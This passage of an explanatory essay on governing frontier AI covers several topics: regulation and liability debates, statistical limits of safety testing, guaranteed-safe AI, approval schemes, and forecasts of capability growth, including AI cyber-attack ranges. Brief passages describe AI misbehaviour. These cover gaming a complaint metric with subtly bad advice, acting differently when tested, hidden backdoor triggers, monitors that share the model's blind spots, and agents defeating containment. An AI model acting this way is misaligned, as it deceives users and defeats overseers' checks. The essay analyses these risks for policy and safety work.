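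David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026, argues that regulation can benefit large developers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that compliance is a fixed cost, which a large developer with one family of models can absorb, but that it "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

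Suppose, for illustration, that the law required a £5 million test for every model family. A developer with one family and £10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on testing, and might well welcome the law. A company with £50 million in revenue and 20 custom models, each counted as a family, would have to spend £100 million, or twice its revenue.

People with very different politics share the suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large companies' request for an exemption from competition law a "ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Yet Karpf also thinks that a handful of unconstrained companies racing for customers and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) likewise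 wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. If the danger is that companies will write the rules, a competent public body is part of the remedy.

The fixed-cost argument also applies much more strongly to compulsory private audits than to a public evaluator. When the state pays the testers, a small company avoids most of the cost, although it still loses staff time and may be delayed by some weeks. Governments can also limit testing to frontier models, which few small companies make. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, so an exemption designed to protect start-ups could leave some of those models untested.

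Sacks would rather rely on developers. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his more specific proposal that developers who want to slow down should just do so, without a waiver from competition law or an approval process that overrides product liability. Europe will strengthen product liability from 9 December 2026, when its rules start treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless.

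Liability has the advantage of leaving the details to the company that knows most about the product. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026), by Josh Marshall, is scathing about Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because large technology companies have for years left others to bear the costs of their products. But it is still hard to trace a harm to its cause, and courts act only after the harm has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of licensing, also worry that liability could discourage useful development. And a company can't fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

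Public testing could make liability work better. An independent record of what a model could do at release would help a victim who has to show that the model was defective or that its developer ignored a known danger, if the institute published the record or a court could obtain it. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. If private evaluators are too close to the industry, that is a reason to have a public one. His stated objection is to compulsory approval, but an institute can run voluntary tests, develop measurement standards and examine foreign models without approving anything.

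## The case that testing cannot keep up with unpredictable models

Some researchers accept that frontier models are unpredictable and conclude that testing is too weak a response. An institute may test a model in thousands of situations before its release, but customers will use it in vastly more, including many that no tester thought of. If nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its design, passing these tests is weak evidence that it will behave safely in situations that weren't tested.

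Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make a similar argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. One of their examples is ChatGPT. Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers try n uses picked at random, each independent of the others. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be an unlikely fluke, so testers who get one can rule large values out. By convention, they rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives is the solution of

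(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, testers still can't distinguish a true failure rate of zero from one of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. An institute would need three million such runs to establish a ceiling of one failure per million.

Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what testing can show. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the failure rate is below about three per million miles.

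The runs also have to be independent. If testers write 50 scenarios and rephrase each one 20 times, but the model responds to the rephrasings alike, the 1,000 runs test only 50 situations. The ceiling on the failure rate is then about 6%.

The bound doesn't hold if real use differs from the test. Suppose that 1% of real uses are of a kind that the testers never tried. The model might fail at every one of these, so after 1,000 clean runs it could still fail about 13,000 times per million uses. A billion more clean runs of the same tests would only lower that to 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that conditions can also change after the test. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

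Attackers make the mismatch between testing and real use worse because they choose their inputs, and they may be better than testers at finding dangerous ones. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A model that can tell a test from real use may create the mismatch itself by behaving differently in each, though whether a model can tell them apart is a question for experiments.

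These limits apply only to clean results, because one convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, whatever the sample size. DSIT never promised that its institute would certify models as safe, which is the claim the statistics refute. The statistics still matter to anyone who relaxes after a clean result, because false reassurance can cancel out a test's value.

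Skilled testers who try to make a model fail will learn more from 1,000 attempts than from 1,000 random runs, although no simple formula gives the size of the advantage. Developers can also add layers of protection. Suppose a model misbehaves in one use in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures. Together they let through one failure per million uses, and testers can check each rate with about 3,000 clean trials instead of the three million needed to check the combined rate directly. But the rates can be multiplied only if the model and the monitor fail independently, and a monitor built from the same model may miss the same cases the model gets wrong.

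### Can anyone foresee the actions of a more capable system?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a stronger claim that doesn't depend on the number of tests. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals.

The proof, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), starts from the assumption that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

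The argument holds up reasonably well for someone who predicts every decision by thought alone, but it covers little else. A mediocre chess player can often guess a grandmaster's next move, for instance when the grandmaster has to recapture a queen, but still loses because a few unforeseen moves are enough. So a less capable predictor can still predict a great deal, though perhaps not the part that matters most. An engineer can also run a copy of a system on a given input and see what it decides, even if the engineer could not have reached that decision unaided. This helps less if the system gives different outputs for identical inputs, or if nobody knows which inputs it will receive.

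Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* concedes that "better-than-random statistical analysis" is still possible despite unpredictability, and such analysis is most of what an institute does.

Another version of the argument, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises from an article by Yampolskiy, uses results from computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. Computational irreducibility is the idea that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. But Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Engineers routinely produce such proofs, for example for controllers that keep a robot from colliding with anything, and they can decline to use a program if they can prove nothing about it.

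The same summary gives a measure of unpredictability called "Bayesian surprise", the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what a system does. Unpredictability is therefore a matter of degree, and a proof that surprise can't be zero doesn't show that it is large or dangerous.

People can often trust a system without being able to predict its exact output. Most people can't predict the digits a calculator will show when it multiplies two eight-digit numbers, but they trust it because they know the answer will be the correct product and can check it by division.

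Knowing the outcome can be enough in harder cases too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chess game in which a novice can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can foresee the result. They conclude that people should expect to lose to AI systems that are much more intelligent than they are and not aligned with human interests. If the systems were aligned, the same ability would help people. Foreseeing the outcome therefore depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve, which is one of the things in doubt with a frontier model.

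A limit on an AI agent's behaviour is useful even when nobody knows the agent's goal. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills, and the bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £100. Nobody can predict which payments the agent will attempt, but the company knows the most it can spend in a day. People already approve many things on this basis. Employers, for example, hire staff without knowing every decision they will make. But a limit covers only what it was designed for, and an agent that cannot overspend may still leak the company's customer records. The limit also has to withstand the agent's own efforts to get around it, which containment failed to do in the incidents Moody recounts.

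### Mathematical guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove such limits instead of inferring them from tests. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The approach called "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or sets a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

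One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification might be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model might describe how the machine turns instructions into DNA. The verifier would have to show that no instruction can produce a sequence on the list. The guarantee would then hold however clever the AI system sending the instructions was, and whether or not anyone understood how it worked.

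Safety is much harder to specify for a general-purpose model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the user and the world that the world model would have to be extremely detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute something measurable, such as user complaints, but a system under strong pressure to avoid complaints might learn to give advice that users don't realize is bad.

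Critics may object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that for human behaviour it can list everything a person might do and require safety in every case. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This last argument seems weak, because a verifier has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can correct it along the way. Their best reply is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

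But the assumptions still have to be right. In a footnote, they suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, over n steps. A system proven to meet its specification will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, that minimum is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000. Where no established theory supplies ε, somebody has to estimate it by comparing the world model with reality. The 3/n bound then applies again, with n now the number of comparisons, so showing that ε is below one in a million takes three million comparisons without an error.

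Guarantees are therefore most promising for the equipment around a model, such as DNA synthesisers, login systems and chips with a remote off switch, because engineers can describe the relevant part of the world precisely. The British government has funded work to extend these guarantees further.

### Power to hold models back

If neither tests nor proofs can show that a model is safe, a government could still slow its development. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast danger, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. An institute without regulatory powers contributes mainly to risk evaluation.

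Approval regulation would add restraint by barring a company from selling a product, or in some cases even developing it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes this for frontier AI, traces the American system for drugs to a disaster in 1937. The company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a drug for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A year later Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

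Massengill's drug had passed its tests, but none of them were for toxicity. The new law could help because chemists already knew how to test for it. Regulators of frontier AI would have no equally good test to require.

The scheme in *Certified Safe* borrows from US aircraft certification and would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Before training, the developer would need authorisation and would have to give the regulator a timeline, security measures and an estimate of how the model's abilities will progress. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The model could go on sale only after passing. One attraction is that the regulator could compare the model's progress with the developer's estimate and treat a large gap as a warning in itself. The report lists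 difficulties including designing reliable experiments and stopping developers from secretly using unapproved models in-house.

Requiring a regulator's approval before release mainly changes what happens when the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive. The developer may release the model anyway if an institute can only advise, but must hold it back if approval is required.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that regulators would resist the strong pressure to let companies continue. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the arguments will be complicated and the judgements unprincipled. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Checking each release may also come too late, because thieves can steal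 unreleased models. Westover would prefer blunter rules that don't require judging individual models, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 combines both approaches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for a law to slow it down. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

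The government could also block releases, internal uses and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company operating unsafely could endanger the public, even if most of the others operated safely. Unlike the approval process that Sacks objected to, the plan would leave product liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

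Amodei also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would not delay the model's release. Its aim is to stop AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can follow. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

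The main advantage of a fixed wait before release is that nobody has to find a danger first. It also gives testers more time, though the benefit is limited. If an institute completed 10,000 independent runs a day without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to about 21 per million uses after 14 days and about three per million after 90. Neither bound would apply to uses that the tests don't resemble. If the developer had already released the model, however, customers would be trying it in real conditions during those weeks.

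Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, so a real law might cause less delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. People who worry about China see any delay as a drawback, which Amodei hopes to offset with tighter controls on chip exports and better security against theft.

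Congress may not pass any of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

The plan would still rely on tests. Somebody would have to measure whether a new model was "significantly" more capable than the last before the wait applied, and officials would need evidence of an unacceptable risk before they blocked a model. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks to the public against their own activities.

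## Can the abilities of the next model be forecast?

An agency that had to decide whether a new model was "significantly" more capable than the last would have an easier job if someone could forecast the model's abilities before training finished. Developers can already forecast an unfinished model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, remarkably well, but customers, criminals and governments don't care much about that measure.

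### What scaling laws predict

During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability q to the token that followed, its error is −ln q. The error is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.7 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The loss is the average error over a large body of text.

The loss falls as developers use more computing power, along a curve known as a scaling law:

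L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

C is the number of calculations in the training run, roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, since nobody can always guess the next word. Researchers find E, a and b by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), put b at about 0.05, using a version of the formula without E. With that value, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts whatever loss remains above E by 11%.

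These gains are small but regular, so a developer can train a few models with little computing power, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a model trained with far more. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But the loss is an average over every kind of text, and a particular skill may hardly affect it. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that learning arithmetic raises the probability a model gives these answers from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those answers falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Someone watching only the average would probably not notice the improvement.

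Developers can sometimes forecast a skill directly. OpenAI predicted fairly accurately how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a chosen set of programming tasks. On another task, however, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. These forecasts also cover only pre-training, so they leave out whatever a model gains from post-training or better tools.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

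Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition by models in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Anyone who had tested only the small models would have concluded that such models couldn't add.

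Later that year Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues defined the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a question has ten parts, and a model gets a mark only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance of getting each part right, and the parts are independent, its chance of a mark is that number multiplied by itself ten times:

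- 80% accuracy per part gives 11% of whole answers right.
- 90% per part gives 35%.
- 99% per part gives 90%.

The model's accuracy on each part of a task rises steadily, but its overall score jumps. When Stanford researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also created false jumps in image models' scores by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

A test with too few questions can also create a false jump (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems, which would make it look as if it had no ability.

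The reply is convincing about what happens inside the models, since a score can jump without any sudden change during training. But a government may care more about the score than about the steady improvement behind it. A hacker who has to get through ten stages to reach a company's payroll gains little from completing nine, so a useful ability to carry out the whole attack can appear quite suddenly.

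A forecaster can measure a model's accuracy on each part of a task, extend that trend, and calculate the chance that the next model will get every part right. But small errors in the forecast for each part can produce large errors in the result. On a ten-part task, if the forecast is 95% per part and the true figure is between 92% and 98%, the rate of complete answers could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The forecaster also has to know what the parts are, which is easy for addition and much harder for an attack that nobody has carried out yet.

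### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Schaeffer and Koyejo were also among the researchers who showed in 2024 that gentler marking doesn't always make a model's abilities predictable. They studied five families of models, with up to 13 billion weights, on twelve common multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured at every stage of the scoring how closely the models' results followed the computing power used to train them.

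1. The model gives the correct option a probability, out of everything it might write next. On a test of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability followed computing power closely (with a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions.
2. The tester ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Only about 40% of the questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
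3. The tester marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability. The correlations fell further.

The biggest loss of predictability comes at the second stage, because the score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 40%. If it divides the rest equally, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the other 60% on a single wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster who had predicted the 40% perfectly would still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

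A better model can even do worse on a multiple-choice question. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct option from 1% to 2% and that of the most likely wrong option from 0.5% to 3%. (The remaining probability is on words that aren't among the options.) The model has become better at predicting the right answer, as a scaling law would suggest, but it now chooses the wrong one.

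Such accidents don't cancel out over a long test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option. Partial credit doesn't restore the lost predictability either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which uses the probability on every option, and found it little more predictable than the rescaled probabilities it is calculated from.

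The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on every question. This may be possible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computing power grows. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work.

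These were small models, and multiple-choice questions are less important now that evaluators give agents long practical tasks. The finding explains why one popular kind of score is hard to forecast, but it can't show that the underlying skills are just as erratic. Combining tests also makes forecasting easier. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gadre and others, who found that results on single tasks were hard to predict but averages over dozens of tests showed a clearer trend. Such averages are less useful to a biosecurity official worried about one particular skill than to an investor who wants to know whether models will improve in general.

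### Forecasting from the length of tasks

Many forecasters now ignore computing power and extend the trend in models' abilities over time. The most popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. Evaluators time experts on a range of tasks (or estimate the times), give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its success rate against the human time. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

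If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so the forecast is very sensitive to d.

The UK institute (AISI) has kept such a record for cyber tasks, which include finding and exploiting software weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when "reasoning" models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared. That rate is equivalent to 5.9-fold growth in a year.

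Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in these tests. Two years of growth would raise that to about two hours at the first rate and more than nine hours at the second. The difference would matter to an official planning a hospital's defences.

Then two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The institute stresses that its curve is "not a future prediction", but the November estimate would have been badly out of date within three months if used as a forecast.

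The test has several limits, which the institute sets out candidly:

- It allows a model only 2.5 million tokens per task and gives it simple tools. This makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do.
- Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once testers removed the token limit.
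- Testers timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.
- The trend rests on a small number of models. Leaving out any one of them moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth in a year.

The second limit is the most serious for forecasting. A test that the best models pass completely can show that they are above the trend, but not how far above. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

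The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack through a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a simulated company network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8 out of 32. On a simulated industrial control system, even the latest models averaged fewer than 1.5 steps out of 7, which the institute called "limited" performance.

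In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the other range, which an earlier version had never completed, in three of ten. A forecast can therefore go out of date even if nobody releases a new model.

The institute built a harder range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in December 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The skill had been growing exponentially for two years, but such growth can look like a step change on a range with a fixed number of steps. As with the ten-part question, steady improvement produces few complete attacks for a long time and then a lot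 of them.

### How solid are the trends?

METR, the non-profit evaluator whose independence Sacks questioned, produces the best-known time horizons, mostly for software tasks. These horizons are also doubling faster than they used to. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. AISI used METR's results to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure for cyber tasks.

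| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, UK institute's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber, UK institute's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software, historical (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Software, 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Software, 2025 to August (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Software, since late 2024 (AISI, from METR's results) | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

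The agreement between software and cyber tasks is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the two evaluators tested many of the same models and hacking is partly a software skill.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) varied these estimates in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as evaluators think, for example, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same.

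Predicting when models will reach a given task length requires both today's horizon and the doubling time. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon moves the predicted date by nearly six months. The estimated doubling time could also be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

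*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fitted a trend to models' progress through the easier range would overestimate their later progress. Difficulty rises more regularly for longer tasks, so the problem should be smaller for forecasts that start from today's models.

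It is unclear whether progress on these tasks is a good guide to progress on other work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

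A plausible reason for the difference is that the automatic rewards developers use for programming and mathematics don't easily extend to choosing research topics. It may take months to learn whether a topic was a good choice. A forecast based on programming could therefore be right about programming but far too optimistic about research strategy.

### When the trend itself speeds up

Anyone who forecasts from a trend line assumes that whatever produced past progress will continue in much the same way. That assumption is doubtful if AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI systems.

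METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for evidence that AI R&D was accelerating there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

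The published part of the case relies on an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

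METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how much AI contributed.

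If a time horizon that had been doubling every 4.7 months started doubling twice as fast, it would grow 34-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold. Nobody has shown that METR's finding applies to cyber tasks in this way, but planners would have to consider the possibility.

Outside forecasters also have poorer data than developers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable.

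A forecast of this kind has already triggered a company's safety rule. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, compared METR's evidence with the policy's wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on a test result.

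### Scoring the forecasters

People can settle whether AI is predictable by publishing forecasts and scoring them against later models. If they only explain results after seeing them, they can argue about it indefinitely.

A few people have forecast something close to the abilities of the next model. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed the true figure would pass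 100 hours by the end of the year.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times. The record therefore doesn't support always expecting more than the experts do.

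Forecasts like Cotra's can also be hard to score. METR had so few long tasks that its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the whole range from Cotra's 20th percentile to the 80th. If the final measurement is as imprecise, nobody will be able to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Evaluators need tasks hard enough for models that don't exist yet, and such tasks are expensive to build and to time.

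A useful forecast would specify the test, the token limit, the tools and the success rate in advance, and give a range with a probability attached. It should also be compared with a simple method, such as extending the latest trend, because an expert who can't beat that method adds little. If an institute published an 80% range for each of 20 models, about 16 of the results should fall inside their ranges. If only 12 did, the ranges would probably be too narrow, because accurate ranges would contain 12 or fewer results only about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if a breakthrough improved every model at once. Forecasts for 20 models released over several years would therefore be better evidence than forecasts for 20 released in one spring.

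The approval scheme described earlier would have developers estimate a model's progress before training it. Institutes could ask for these estimates even without approval powers, and could also make their own. The UK institute already runs its cyber tasks under a fixed token limit, so once it has enough longer tasks, it would only need to publish its expected score before each test.

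## Why one model's behaviour varies from case to case

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's score, customers would not know whether the model will succeed at their next task. Suppose a model scores 80%. If it always fails at the same fifth of its tasks, customers can learn to do those tasks themselves. If it has a one-in-five chance of failing at any task, they have to check everything.

### Random choice among likely words

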